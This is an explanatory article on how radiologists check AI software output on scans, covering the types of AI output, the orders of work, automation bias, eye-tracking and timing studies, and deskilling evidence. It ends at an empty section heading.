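# How radiologists check AI output, and whether they miss more when checking replaces a full reading

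## What does a radiologist do when checking AI output instead of reading the scan unaided?

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from images of the inside of the body. These images include X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections from many X-ray measurements, and magnetic resonance (MR), which uses magnetic fields and radio waves. Radiologists call interpreting images "reading", and they write a report on each examination for the doctor who requested it.

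For most of the field's history, radiologists began with the images alone. Many hospitals now also run scans through artificial intelligence (AI) software, usually a neural network, which is a program trained on large numbers of past images to recognise signs of disease. Its output can be on the screen before the radiologist looks at the scan. Part of reading then becomes checking, which Knowable Magazine describes as evaluating AI decisions that are nearly all correct and picking out the few that are wrong.

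A radiologist checking AI output judges the spots the software has boxed and looks for anything it has missed. The second task takes much more work, because the radiologist has to search the images just as if there were no software. Much of the worry about AI in radiology is about whether radiologists still do this search.

### An unaided reading

A screening mammogram usually consists of four X-ray images, one from above and one at a slant from the side for each breast. The radiologist compares the left and right breasts side by side, because normal breasts are roughly mirror images and a difference between them can be the first sign of a tumour. The radiologist also compares the images with those from earlier screening rounds, because a dense patch that hasn't changed in six years is much less worrying than a new one. The radiologist checks each view for lumps and tissue that seems to pucker,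 adjusts the contrast where the breast is dense, and magnifies the image to look for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that sometimes accompany early cancer.

In breast screening, the radiologist's main decision is whether to recall the woman for further tests. American radiologists, and many elsewhere, record their assessment on the American College of Radiology's BI-RADS scale. Category 0 means the images are inconclusive and the woman needs more imaging, 1 is negative, 2 benign, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious, 5 highly suggestive of cancer, and 6 cancer already proved by biopsy. A radiologist would typically give a new cluster of calcium specks on a screening mammogram a 0 and recall the woman. European programmes usually use double reading, in which two radiologists read each examination independently. If only one wants a recall, the decision goes to a third reader or a joint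 discussion.

A chest CT is a stack of several hundred slices, and the radiologist scrolls through it more than once because a screen cannot usefully show the whole range of CT densities at once. With the contrast set for lung (a "lung window"), small nodules stand out against dark air, while the heart and lymph nodes merge into flat white. A soft-tissue window shows the lymph nodes but hides lung detail, and a bone window shows the ribs and spine. The radiologist also uses the workstation to reconstruct the stack as seen from the front or side, which helps distinguish a nodule from a blood vessel. Both can look like a round white dot on a single slice, but a vessel continues through neighbouring slices as a tube. After finding a nodule, the radiologist measures it with on-screen calipers and does the same on the earlier scan, since growth is a main reason for suspicion.

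An MR examination includes several series of images of the same body part, each sensitive to a different property of the tissue. The radiologist scrolls through them side by side. A fresh stroke can be bright on one series and nearly invisible on another.

Last, the radiologist dictates the report, organ by organ, with a short conclusion. While reading the scan, radiologists also find things the referring doctor didn't ask about, such as a tumour deposit in the spine of a patient scanned for suspected pneumonia. Software for lung nodules will not mark that deposit, so it takes over only part of the radiologist's search.

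### The four kinds of AI output

The most familiar type of AI output is a mark, or prompt, which is a box, outline or score placed on the image to show a suspected finding. The AI takes over the search for whatever abnormality the software covers. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, give lung nodules, brain lesions and fractures as typical targets. The AI can make two kinds of error. A false mark is placed on something that is not disease, such as a vessel, and an AI miss is a real abnormality that the AI does not mark or rates as normal. Radiologists check a suspected false mark as they would any other finding, by scrolling through it or changing the window. According to Knowable Magazine, they typically cannot see how a neural network reached its result, so a radiologist who sees nothing inside a box has to decide without an explanation whether anything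 is there.

Other software gives the whole examination a score or label, such as rating a mammogram 9 out of 10 for suspicion or labelling a chest X-ray "normal". It takes over the radiologist's overall judgement of whether anything is wrong. This output is also the hardest to check, because a "normal" label doesn't point to a place in the image. To verify it, the radiologist has to do a complete unaided reading, so the label saves no work.

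Some software outlines a nodule, an organ or a tumour and computes its diameter or volume, replacing the radiologist's caliper measurements. Hartsock and colleagues note that outlining by hand can be slow and can vary between doctors. The radiologist still searches the scan, but now checks whether the software's outline follows the edge or has run into a neighbouring vessel and made a stable nodule appear to have grown.

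When AI drafts the report, the radiologist no longer dictates it. If a language model has only rearranged the radiologist's own findings into a standard format, a person has already read the images. Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, can write the report from the scan itself, so the draft replaces the radiologist's search and judgement as well as the wording. The radiologist can then confirm a line like "no fluid around the lungs" only by looking at the images. According to Hartsock and colleagues, most of these models handle chest X-rays because large collections of chest X-rays paired with reports exist; there is less work on CT and MR.

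### Four orders of work

What the radiologist does depends largely on when the AI output appears. In an invented example, a 64-year-old former smoker has a 350-slice chest CT, which is processed by AI software that marks lung nodules. The software marks a 7 mm nodule in the right lung but misses a 9 mm nodule against the lining of the left lung. It also wrongly marks a branching vessel. The scan shows an enlarged lymph node between the lungs too, a kind of finding the software does not cover.

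In second-reader use, the radiologist reads the images unaided, then sees the AI output and reconsiders. She scrolls through all 350 slices in each window and, if all goes well, notes both nodules and the lymph node. Then she switches on the AI marks. One is on the 7 mm nodule she already found, and the other is on the vessel, so she dismisses it. If she had overlooked the nodule, the mark would have given her a second chance to find it. The AI's miss does no harm as long as she searched properly herself. She might hurry her search because she knows the marks are coming, but the procedure still requires her to do it.

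In concurrent use, the radiologist sees the AI output while she reads. She scrolls through the same 350 slices, now with two boxes among them. She may look between the boxes as carefully as she would have without them, or her attention may settle on the boxed slices so that she skims the rest. The order of work doesn't show which she did, but whether she finds the 9 mm nodule depends on it. If she misses it, the report won't show whether she searched that part of the lung and failed to see it or barely looked there.

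In first-reader use, the radiologist looks at the AI output first and then at some or all of the original images. She opens a list of two findings, jumps to each, keeps the nodule and deletes the vessel. This order lets her routinely skip a full search. She can still find the unmarked nodule and the lymph node if she scrolls through the whole stack, but they never appear on her screen if she views only the slices around the marks. An experiment on brain aneurysms in MR scans used this AI-first order.

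Triage sorts examinations by AI score before any radiologist opens them, so that some get a quicker reading or fewer readers. The invented CT would probably score high and get a full reading because it has a clear nodule. If it held only the lymph node and the nodule that the AI misses, it would score low and get a quick reading, so the radiologist would search less thoroughly on a scan the AI had got wrong. In a double-reading programme, low-scoring scans might go to one radiologist instead of two. The German PRAIM study of breast screening used triage. A milder version only reorders the worklist, so that a suspected brain bleed comes up ahead of routine scans. Every examination still gets its reading, but a patient whose bleed the AI missed may wait longer. Triage doesn't determine how the radiologist reads the scans in each group, and the AI's marks may be on from the start or switched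 on later.

Few studies compare second-reader use, where the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI output, with concurrent use, where the output is available from the start. Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, reviewed 17 studies of readers assessing lung nodules on CT with and without AI. Two of the studies tried both methods, and readers found about 2 percentage points more of the nodules with second-reader use. Ewals and colleagues still thought concurrent use much more feasible in practice, because it shortened the reading while second-reader use lengthened it. The evidence for the difference in detection is weak, since it comes from only two studies and the reviewers judged all 17 to be at high risk of bias in some respect. Only ten of the papers described how the AI results appeared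 to the reader, and only eight described what the reader could do with them, so it is hard to tell what sort of checking produced many of the published gains in accuracy.

### Measures of accuracy and names for errors

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or program labels abnormal. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels normal. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10,000 women attend screening, 60 of them have breast cancer, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The software would flag 54 of the cancers and miss 6. It would also flag 497 of the 9,940 healthy women. A radiologist who checks the flagged mammograms would find cancer in about one in ten and get plenty of practice at overruling the AI. A radiologist who checks the 9,449 mammograms labelled normal would encounter a wrong label about once in 1,600. Any rare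 disease would produce a similar imbalance.

Even a program that outperforms the average radiologist can need a radiologist to check its output. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical program that detects 95% of lung nodules where radiologists detect 90%. He argued that the radiologist will find some of the remaining 5% because human and artificial intelligence differ. To find them, the radiologist has to keep looking for nodules the program missed.

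Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own reading of the image. For example, a radiologist might judge a lump to be a harmless cyst, see a high AI score, look again and find nothing new, but recall the patient anyway. Complacency is checking an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of the company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that it would be a warning sign if a radiologist accepted 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is only 95% accurate.

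Either tendency can lead to a mistake about a patient. An omission error is overlooking something because the AI did not mark it, as when the software misses a small brain bleed on a head CT and the radiologist does too. A commission error is accepting something wrong because it was in the AI output. For example, a radiologist might report a clot in a lung artery where the AI had marked a blur from the patient's breathing, and the patient would then take blood thinners unnecessarily.

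The "because" in both definitions is hard to establish in a single case, since radiologists also miss bleeds when they read unaided. Knowable Magazine cites estimates that the average human error rate with diagnostic images is 3 to 5 percent. To show that the AI made the difference, researchers need to know what comparable readers would have done without it. One method is the reader study, an experiment in which radiologists read a fixed set of past cases, often enriched to contain far more disease than they would see in practice. In screening, researchers can also follow people over time and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next screening round.

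### How common the tools are

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, downloaded the list in March 2026 and counted 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025. The FDA granted 331 of them in 2025, compared with an average of two a year between 1995 and 2015. Radiology accounts for 76% of the total, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The FDA's log of device news, *CDRH New* (2026), records updates to the list in June and September. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, gives a September total of more than 1,600.

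These totals overstate how many different tools a radiologist might have to check. Lee and Youn point out that an updated device counts again if it received a new authorisation, and the radiology group includes software for planning radiation therapy. They also stress that an authorised device is not necessarily in use. Authorisation doesn't show that patients do better, either. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 devices to registered prospective trials, and found 3 whose evaluation covered outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

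Figures on actual use are older and weaker. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of European Society of Radiology members, in which 690 of the 27,700 invited (2.5%) replied. Of the 276 who had used AI in clinical routine, 185 used it to help interpret images, most commonly to detect or mark specific findings, and 111 used it to prioritise examinations. Because so few replied, and those who did were probably keener on AI than their colleagues, the survey is a better guide to what radiologists used AI for than to how many used it. In *This job has become the ultimate case study*, a CNN report by Eadicicco from early 2026, radiology experts named a similar mix of uses: deciding which scans to read first, improving image quality and helping to summarise reports.

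Drafted reports are the newest of the four outputs, and how they will be regulated is unsettled. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device built on generative AI, the kind that composes text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). That month AuntMinnie (2026) reported that the FDA had given a "breakthrough" designation to an Aidoc tool that analyses chest X-rays and generates reports. The designation speeds up review but is not an authorisation. In August the FDA issued a discussion paper on how to assess generative devices before and after they reach the market, with comments open until 19 October.

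## How do radiologists' habits change once the AI has looked first?

A signed report doesn't show how thoroughly the radiologist searched, so researchers have asked radiologists and their colleagues about their work and have recorded readers' eye movements.

### What staff say

*Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice* (Nilsen, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 of the 40 staff in a Swedish hospital's radiology department, held between September 2023 and May 2024. The interviewees were seven radiologists, four technologists (who operate the scanners) and one physician assistant. The department's software flagged abnormalities on several types of scan, including unsuspected blood clots in the lungs.

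One radiologist described reading in parallel with the software and coming to trust it when the two results matched. This is a weak test, because the results also match when the radiologist and the software have both missed the same clot. False marks are easy to notice, and a technologist in the department said the software very rarely produced one. An AI miss leaves no mark on the screen, so the radiologist learns of it only by finding the abnormality herself. If she trusts the software and searches less closely, she will find fewer of its misses and may trust it even more. Trying the software on the hospital's own cases is a better test, and another radiologist said staff had done this with somewhere between a hundred and a thousand cases before they began using it.

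Nilsen and colleagues concluded that staff cared little about how the software reached its results because seeing it perform well had led them to trust it. This is the researchers' inference; they do not quote anyone saying that explanations were unimportant.

Another radiologist said the software relieved radiologists of boring, slow work in which it was easy to miss something. This could mean that radiologists now search less, or that they search as before but worry less. Only one person made the remark, so we can't tell from it which is more common.

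The clearest changes came after the AI flagged a scan. The department had to decide who was responsible for following up. Some patients stayed longer and heard about the finding before going home, so technologists spoke to radiologists more often.

All 12 volunteered in reply to an email, which Nilsen and colleagues acknowledge may have attracted people who already liked AI. None of the interviewers had a background in radiology, which may have limited how far they could press for technical detail.

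Radiologists at a Dutch academic hospital were less enthusiastic. *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine* (Drogt, 2024) reports interviews from 2020 and 2021 with ten radiologists, along with pathologists and computer scientists. The radiologists mainly referred to software that detects clots in the lung arteries. They considered it very accurate but still had to verify its results. Some found its alerts disruptive, and an alert also meant going back to the patient's images. Most saw themselves as the "final check" on the AI's output. Here too, sceptics were reluctant to take part, although the researchers approached some personally and recruited a few.

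Drogt's list of the hospital's AI tools shows how much the checking can vary. For scans ordered to look for clots, it gives the risk to patients as low because radiologists always check those scans anyway, but lists the benefit as depending on a high level of trust. The full check that protects patients also limits how much work the software can save. For bone age, which doctors estimate from an X-ray of a child's hand, the software produces the result on its own. The radiologist no longer estimates the age and only checks whether the software has outlined the joints correctly, which is a real change of habit.

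### How often doctors open the AI result

Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea has run detection software on every adult chest X-ray since March 2020. In July 2021, Shin, Lee and colleagues surveyed all 194 of its doctors about the software (*Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence*, 2023). Of the 123 who responded, 91 answered every question, and only 13 of those were radiologists.

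Radiologists said they consulted the AI result for an average of 83% of the chest X-rays they read, compared with 46% for doctors in other specialties. Survey respondents could give several reasons for consulting it. Three-quarters, including all 13 radiologists, said it lowered the risk of missing something. About a third said the result was easy to open, and 28%, including six of the radiologists, said checking it had become routine. Only 20% cited the AI's accuracy.

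Most of these doctors described the AI as a safety net for their own reading. The hospital's image viewer partly encourages them to read the X-ray before checking the AI's output, because the original image comes first and the doctor scrolls down to see the marked copy. But the viewer can also show the AI's overall abnormality score on the worklist, so a radiologist may see the score before opening the image. The published answers do not show whether the doctors looked first at the X-ray or at the AI's output, and people do not always judge their own routines accurately.

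The order of work is also unclear where hospitals use software for lung nodules. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency* describes two Beijing hospitals where a junior radiologist drafts the report on a chest CT and a senior radiologist reviews it. The software now analyses each scan automatically, and both radiologists can consult its results. We can't tell from this description whether the junior radiologist searches every slice before looking at the software's marks or goes straight from mark to mark. The senior radiologist's review may also be less independent than before, since the same AI output can influence both readers.

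### What eye trackers record

An eye tracker uses a camera to follow a radiologist's pupils and calculate where on the screen they are looking. It records fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps from one spot to another.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, used eye tracking to study concurrent use. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes on the screen, then read the same images without boxes at least two weeks later. Of the 180 X-rays, 120 showed a single nodule or mass and 60 were normal. The researchers placed the boxes themselves to simulate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the readers these figures. Of the 120 abnormal images, 96 had a box in the right place, 12 had no box, and 12 had a box only in the wrong place. Twelve of the normal images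 had a false box.

The main analysis covered the images with a correct box. When the boxes were shown, the readers' eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed on it 1.3 seconds longer. The readers also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each image, and their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding fast and verifying thoroughly.

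The three radiologists differed greatly, which the averages don't show. In the table, the first figure in each pair is from the session without boxes and the second is from the session with them.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median seconds per image, nodule correctly marked | 10.2 / 14.6 | 4.4 / 5.2 | 8.6 / 13.2 |
| Median share of lungs covered, same images | 68% / 86% | 47% / 53% | 62% / 74% |
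| Correct out of 12, nodule present but no box | 7 / 8 | 8 / 2 | 5 / 7 |
| Correct out of 12, healthy with a false mark | 12 / 11 | 7 / 2 | 12 / 10 |

Radiologist 2 read fastest, looked at only about half of the lung area, and agreed with the simulated AI on 95% of the images with boxes on. This worked very well when the boxes were right, but Radiologist 2 was nearly always wrong when they were wrong. The other two radiologists did slightly better on unmarked nodules when the boxes were shown than when they weren't, perhaps because they were searching more widely. Each group had 12 images, and only Radiologist 2's results changed by more than two images.

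Radiologist 2's search also changed when there was no box. On unmarked healthy images, this reader's gaze path was less than half as long in the session with boxes as in the session without them, while the other two readers' paths were longer. Radiologist 2 may have taken the absence of a box as a signal to move on. These figures come from an appendix that appears to have the two sessions' labels swapped, since its values for the correctly marked images are the reverse of those in the main table.

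A bigger problem is that the session with boxes always came first. By the second session the readers had seen every image once and were used to the equipment, so they might have read faster and looked around less even if nothing else had changed. By contrast, in a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, summarised by Matsumoto and colleagues, readers with AI support looked longer at the lesions but covered less of the breast, and their accuracy improved.

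### When the AI fills in the report

In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) tested a report drafted by AI instead of marks. At University Hospital Aachen in Germany, eight readers reported on the same 35 intensive care chest X-rays in three sessions, at least two weeks apart. In the first, they typed a report in their own words. In the second, they filled in a structured form, grading listed findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. In the third, an AI model had already filled in the form, and they could accept or change its entries. Four readers were novices, two of them medical students, and the other four were residents (doctors training as radiologists) who had each reported between about 1,800 and 6,600 chest X-rays.

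Average time per X-ray fell from 88 seconds with free text to 37 with an empty form and 25 with a form prefilled by the AI. Khoobi and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each report with the majority vote of six expert radiologists, using Cohen's kappa, a score for agreement beyond chance in which 1 is perfect. Kappa hardly changed between free text (0.58) and the empty form (0.60), but rose to 0.71 with the prefilled form.

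The readers' total fixation time on the X-ray also fell, from 18 seconds with free text to 11 with the empty form and 8 with the prefilled one. Nearly all of this drop came from the novices, who went from 28 seconds to 17 and then 9. The more experienced readers spent 6 to 8 seconds looking at the image with all three methods. None of the differences in gaze between the empty and prefilled forms was statistically significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the form changed how readers looked at the X-rays than that the AI did.

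The form also affected where readers looked. They concentrated on the central and lower parts of the lungs, which mattered most for the findings on the list, and paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to anything outside the lungs and heart. The experimental form had no place to record a collapsed lung or a bone abnormality. A list of expected findings can narrow a search even without AI, and an AI-drafted report also gives the reader such a list.

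These readers edited the AI's entries, and their edits made the reports less accurate overall. The entries would have scored 0.81 without any changes. Khoobi and colleagues suggest that the readers were too ready to override the software, which they had been told was a work in progress that might make mistakes. Six of the eight said they had little trust in it. However, the model was trained on X-rays from the same hospital, which gave it an advantage in matching that hospital's grading, and the same edits might have helped at another hospital.

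Readers looked more with boxes on the screen and less with a prefilled form. The type of AI output might explain the difference, since a box gives the reader a place to inspect and a prefilled line needs only agreement. Practice alone could also explain some of both results, because the readers in both experiments looked least in their last session, which was the one without boxes in Matsumoto's study and the one with AI in Khoobi's. Khoobi and colleagues argue against this for their own study, because the readers sped up abruptly when they started using the form and did not become more accurate until the AI was added. Randomising the order of the sessions would have dealt with the problem in both studies.

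### What gaze can show about thoroughness

Eye tracking is the most direct evidence available on whether AI marks draw a reader's search away from the rest of the scan, because it can show that the reader never looked at part of the image. For example, if the gaze record is complete and the reader's eyes never went near the top of the left lung, the reader did not inspect that area closely.

Gaze coverage is much weaker evidence that someone did search properly. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into small squares and counted a square as covered if the gaze path passed within 50 pixels of it, so a quick sweep across the lung counts as much as a careful look. Readers can also rest their eyes on a nodule and not recognise it, or recognise it and decide it is harmless. Radiologist 2 may have done something like this. On the few images with an unmarked nodule and no box, this reader's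 gaze path was longer with boxes on than without, but the reader got most of them wrong. Studies of cancers that the AI missed have examined this more closely.

Less time looking at an X-ray does not always mean a worse search. When the Aachen readers wrote free text, the experienced ones looked at the X-ray for less than a third as long as the novices and were more accurate. An experienced radiologist who looks for less time once AI is available might be skimming, or might have settled a question sooner. To tell which, researchers need to know where the abnormality is and whether the reader's eyes reached it. Khoobi and colleagues could not do this because their X-rays showed several findings at once, without exact outlines.

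Both experiments used single flat images in a laboratory, and the readers knew a camera was recording their eyes. The Aachen readers could not zoom in or see earlier scans. A radiologist scrolling through 350 CT slices late in a shift has far more chances to skip something, and less reason to take extra care when no one is recording her.

### Whether the skill lasts

A radiologist can catch an abnormality the AI missed only if she can still find it unaided. Radiologists who mostly check AI output might lose that ability through lack of practice, which researchers call deskilling. Nilsen and colleagues regard the extent of deskilling in radiology as an open question. For *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Sánchez searched the medical literature in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. Sánchez selected the studies alone and did not aim to be exhaustive,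 so there may be others.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy, not radiology. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw boxes around suspicious spots on the live video. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists in Poland did without AI, some before their centres introduced it and some after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies done before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those done after.

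According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk said the result was a surprise and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. A comparison of two periods can't rule out other causes, such as changes in the patients or the endoscopists' workload. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned against blaming AI alone.

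A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced endoscopists, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results before and after AI were almost the same.

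The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some of their colonoscopies when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result would reflect a habit of looking less carefully more than a lost ability. That would be only partly reassuring for radiologists, because hospitals that adopt AI usually intend to keep it. Their radiologists would be in the same position as the Polish endoscopists whenever the software failed or did not cover a scan.

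The colonoscopy results may also not apply to radiology. An endoscopist has to steer the camera, expose the bowel wall and recognise what is on the screen, while a radiologist works from finished images and can go back over them.

Trainees may never acquire the skill at all, a problem Wu (2026) calls "never-skilling" in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. Experienced radiologists have seen thousands of normal and abnormal scans and can sense when a result looks wrong. Trainees who have AI help from the start may get less practice with difficult cases and make fewer of the mistakes they would learn from. Wu proposes letting them interpret a scan on their own before showing them the AI's assessment. The argument is plausible, but Wu offers no data for it.

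The limited data on training again come mainly from colonoscopy, and they are mixed. The title of a retrospective study by Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, states that AI in early training improves trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six endoscopists. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced group's improvement did not clearly persist without the AI. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that last phase.

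The Swedish radiology staff believed that the software sharpened junior colleagues' skills, but nobody tested this. The Aachen novices scored 0.54 with free text and 0.71 with the AI's entries, the same as the more experienced readers, so a supervisor who saw only the AI-assisted reports could not have told the two groups apart. Khoobi and colleagues did not retest the novices without AI, so it is unknown whether the novices had learned to recognise the findings or only to accept the right entries.

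## How much time does checking save, and where does the time come from?

AI marks save a radiologist time only if they let her skip or shorten some part of an unaided reading. Suppose she takes F seconds to read a scan unaided. With marks on the screen, she spends s seconds searching the images and c seconds checking each of m marks. The time saved is then

F − s − m·c

If she searches as fully as before, s equals F and the result is −m·c. She is slower with the AI than without it because she does the full search and also checks the marks.

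Suppose an unaided reading of the former smoker's chest CT takes 300 seconds, and the AI's two marks, one on a nodule and one on a vessel, take 10 seconds each to check. A radiologist who still searches every slice finishes in 320 seconds, 20 more than without the AI. If she skims between the marks and searches for only 220 seconds, she finishes in 240 and saves 60. With eight marks, checking would take 80 seconds, which is all the time she saved by skimming.

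The formula counts the whole of an unaided reading as search, but radiologists also spend time deciding what a finding is, measuring it and writing the report. Of the 300 seconds, perhaps 180 go on searching, 40 on deciding, 30 on measuring and 50 on writing. If the software measures the nodule and drafts the report, measuring and writing might take 35 seconds instead of 80. The radiologist could then search every slice, check both marks and still finish 25 seconds early. She might also decide faster because the AI agrees with her. A shorter reading time therefore doesn't prove that she searched less. To find out, researchers would have to time each part of the reading separately, but most have timed only the whole reading.

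### Lung nodules: marks during the reading or after it

Six of the papers on lung nodules that Ewals and colleagues reviewed gave reading times. Concurrent use of AI shortened reading by 11 to 30%, and second-reader use lengthened it by 11 to 26%. In the brain aneurysm experiment, readers looked at the AI output first and took 136 seconds instead of 179.

Two of the reviewed studies timed both orders of work. Hsu and colleagues had six readers assess 150 scans, and Hu and colleagues had nine readers assess 117.

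| | Unaided | Concurrent use | Second-reader use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu: mean seconds per scan | 156 | 124 | 197 |
| Hsu: share of nodules found | 64% | 80% | 82% |
| Hu: mean seconds per scan | 235 | 165 | 294 |
| Hu: share of nodules found | 44% | 65% | 67% |

In second-reader use, the marks appear after a full reading, so the extra time is an estimate of m·c, the total time spent checking marks. It was 41 seconds in Hsu's study and 59 in Hu's. If checking took equally long in concurrent use, Hsu's readers spent only 83 of their 124 seconds on everything else, about half of what they had spent unaided. That probably exaggerates the change, because a radiologist who sees a mark while searching has to judge the nodule only once. If the marks instead added no time in concurrent use, Hsu's readers cut the time they spent on everything else by a fifth. For Hu's readers, the same two assumptions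 give cuts of 55% and 30%. Readers may have saved some of this time on measuring, since Hsu's software also supplied each nodule's diameter and volume, but it is hard to see how they could have saved so much without searching less.

They still found far more nodules than they had without AI. However, these percentages combine the nodules that the AI marked with those it missed, so a large gain in detecting the marked nodules could hide a loss in detecting the others.

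A study by Vassallo and colleagues, also in the review, gives a rough estimate of c. Three radiologists read each scan first and then classified any AI marks that didn't match their own, which added 33 seconds per scan. The software placed an average of 3.8 false marks on each scan and occasionally marked a nodule the reader had overlooked, so each mark took about 8 seconds. The time per mark varies between studies. Hsu's readers needed 41 seconds with software that placed fewer than one false mark per scan, possibly because they also rechecked unmarked parts of the scan.

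Showing the AI's marks after the radiologist's own reading added a similar amount of time in two older studies collected by Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024) in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*. Radiologists spent 23 seconds reviewing the AI's results on mammograms that had taken them 118 seconds to read, and 22 seconds on CT scans that had taken 75.

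### Chest X-rays on which the AI finds nothing

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) timed 11 radiologists at Yongin Severance Hospital, where radiologists said they consulted the AI on 83% of chest X-rays. The study covered 18,680 chest X-rays read between September and December 2021. The hospital's image viewer showed the AI results for two of the four months and hid them for the other two. The researchers used the viewer's logs to measure the time from opening the image to transcribing the report.

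The average reading time per X-ray fell from 14.8 seconds without AI to 13.3 with it. On X-rays where the AI found nothing, it fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Where the AI found an abnormality, it hardly changed (18.4 seconds without AI and 18.6 with it).

When the AI finds nothing on an X-ray, there are no marks to check (m = 0 in the formula), so the saving of about two seconds must come from searching less, deciding faster or writing less. Shin and colleagues suggest that radiologists reported normal X-rays with more confidence once they had seen the AI result. The radiologists may also have looked at less of the image, and reading times don't distinguish between these explanations.

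The overall saving of 1.5 seconds is slightly too large, because 37% of the X-rays in the AI months had a high abnormality score, compared with 45% in the other months. With the same mix in both periods, the saving would be about 1.2 seconds. Shin and colleagues think the radiologists may have picked easy X-rays from the worklist, where the AI scores were visible. They also excluded 2,472 readings of more than about 51 seconds as outliers. That makes sense if the radiologist was interrupted, but it would also remove cases where she spent a long time puzzling over an AI mark.

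The pattern is similar in mammography. In the German PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the AI tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it left unclassified. The researchers could not time readings in the group without AI.

### Readers who slowed down

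Children with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, a rare inherited condition that makes cancer much more likely, have regular whole-body MR scans. In *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Moturu, Komolafe and colleagues (2026) tested software that adds an overlay colouring possible tumours red on these scans. Two radiologists each read 25 scans with the overlay and then 25 different scans without it. Both took longer on average with the overlay, though one only marginally.

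The formula suggests why. Tumours fill a tiny part of a whole-body scan, and the software coloured between 50 and 20,000 times as many healthy pixels as tumour pixels, so the readers had a lot of red areas to check. The software also missed tumours, finding 27 of 53 in one set of scans and 6 of 7 in another, so the readers had good reason to keep searching. Moturu and colleagues thought the readers were double-checking both the coloured and uncoloured areas.

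Both radiologists took longer with the overlay, but one marked more places as possible tumours than without it, and the other marked fewer. The study is too small to show which response is typical. Both also read the scans with the overlay first, so practice may have made the later scans quicker to read.

Radiologists who check for brain haemorrhages have complained about false marks too. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists at a national American service that reads scans remotely, where software marked suspected bleeds on head CTs. Only 7 of the 65 agreed that the software had reduced their reading time, and 22, including 12 of the 23 specialists in brain imaging, agreed that the extra time spent on false marks outweighed the benefits.

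In written comments, radiologists blamed many false marks on harmless calcium deposits and on streaks in the image. Some said false marks led to extra consultations with colleagues, which a measurement of reading time alone would not include. Others said the AI result sometimes arrived after they had dictated the report, too late to save any time.

Only 4 of the 65 said they scrutinised a scan less thoroughly when the AI had labelled it negative. If the others described their habits accurately, s was close to F for most of them, and the formula would predict the lack of savings they reported. But these are opinions, and Del Gaizo and colleagues did not time anyone.

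### Measuring and writing

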